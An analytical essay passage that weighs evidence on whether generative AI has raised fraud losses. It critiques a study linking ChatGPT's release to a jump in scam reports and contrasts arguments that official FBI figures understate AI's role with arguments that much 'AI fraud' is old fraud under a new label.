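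The estimate is less precise than it appears. Busy weeks for scam reports tend to follow one another, so 145 weeks contain less information than 145 independent observations. When Luu and Samuel allowed for this and controlled for the price of Bitcoin, the jump was 700, but the interval widened to between 58 and 1,342, and the change in trend was no longer statistically significant. The fitted lines in the main model add up to only about 163,000 reports, but the researchers collected 281,115, so it seems they fitted the model to only part of the data.

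A larger problem is that other things changed at about the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Its collapse left many customers anxious to recover money, which gave fraudsters suitable targets and a believable story. The Bitcoin price doesn't fully capture an event like this. A reporting site can also receive more reports because it has become better known or easier to use.

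The speed of the jump is evidence against ChatGPT being the main cause. Gangs would have needed time to discover the tool and change how they worked, and victims of long frauds often report them months later. A gradual increase would therefore be easier to attribute to AI.

Luu and Samuel's other dataset gives another reason for doubt. They applied the same method to 464 million reports of internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and other malicious activity, and found that these also jumped when ChatGPT appeared, by 1.12 million a week, or about a quarter. A chatbot might help someone write an attack program, but it is hard to see how it could increase the world's malicious traffic by a quarter almost at once. If something else caused that jump, such as a change in reporting, something else could have caused the increase in scam reports too.

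Luu and Samuel warn that causality "must be interpreted with caution". Researchers could check reports on the same site of a crime that language models don't help commit. If those reports also jumped, ChatGPT would be an unlikely cause. Researchers could also rerun the analysis with dozens of false release dates and see how often a jump of this size appears. The study shows that reports increased around the end of 2022, but gives little reason to attribute most of the increase to ChatGPT.

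### The case that official figures are too low

Official figures may understate the effect, mainly because victims are unlikely to notice the most useful forms of AI. A victim may suspect that a video is fake but cannot tell that a fluent message was translated from another language. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers in the scam compounds used ChatGPT daily. The FBI puts American losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion in 2025 and attributes the crime largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If most of those groups worked as the insiders described, frauds involving AI accounted for around a third of all losses reported to the FBI, rather than the official 4%.

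Using AI in a fraud doesn't mean that AI caused the loss. But if AI had raised these gangs' income by just 14%, it would have caused about $900 million of additional losses from this one type of fraud, as much as the FBI's figure for all AI-related complaints.

Official totals also miss many losses. According to Gallup, victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about only 20% of scams that cost them $2,000 or more, and 3% of those that cost them less than $125. If generative models have made small frauds profitable by making it cheaper to converse with victims, much of the growth in fraud would be in the cases that people report least.

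### The case that AI is mostly a new label

Fraud was growing quickly before generative models were widely available. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or 57% a year. From 2022 to 2025, they grew by 27% a year. In dollars, the average annual increase was slightly larger after ChatGPT's release, at $3.5 billion compared with $3.1 billion.

Complaints about some of the fastest-growing frauds rarely mention AI. Losses to government impersonation almost doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $7 million of the 2025 total. Technical support fraud more than doubled in two years, and complaints that mentioned AI made up less than 1% of its losses. Across all types of crime, reported losses grew by $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if AI-related losses had been zero in 2024, the $893 million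 in 2025 would account for only about a fifth of that growth.

Relabelling can make an old fraud look new. A false endorsement that used a photograph can be labelled a deepfake scam once the photograph is animated, and a fake trading platform can be labelled AI fraud once its owner adds "AI" to the name. The victim, the payment and the loss may be the same as before.

This is a convincing argument against counting every AI-related loss as an additional loss. It is weaker evidence that AI has little effect, because nobody knows whether fraud would have kept growing without AI. The rapid growth from 2020 to 2022 began during the pandemic, when people spent more time online, and might have slowed or reversed without AI. Steady growth could therefore hide a substantial effect of AI. The small number of AI mentions also doesn't rule out hidden uses such as translation.

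Both arguments can be partly right. Offenders may use AI in a large share of fraud while it adds only modestly to total losses, and present evidence can't show whether the increase is closer to zero or to several billion dollars a year. Offenders' internal records would be more informative than another year of complaints. If an operation gave language models to some teams months before others, records as detailed as the "Scam Empire" spreadsheets could show whether the teams that got them first handled more leads, persuaded a larger share of them to pay, or only cost less to run.
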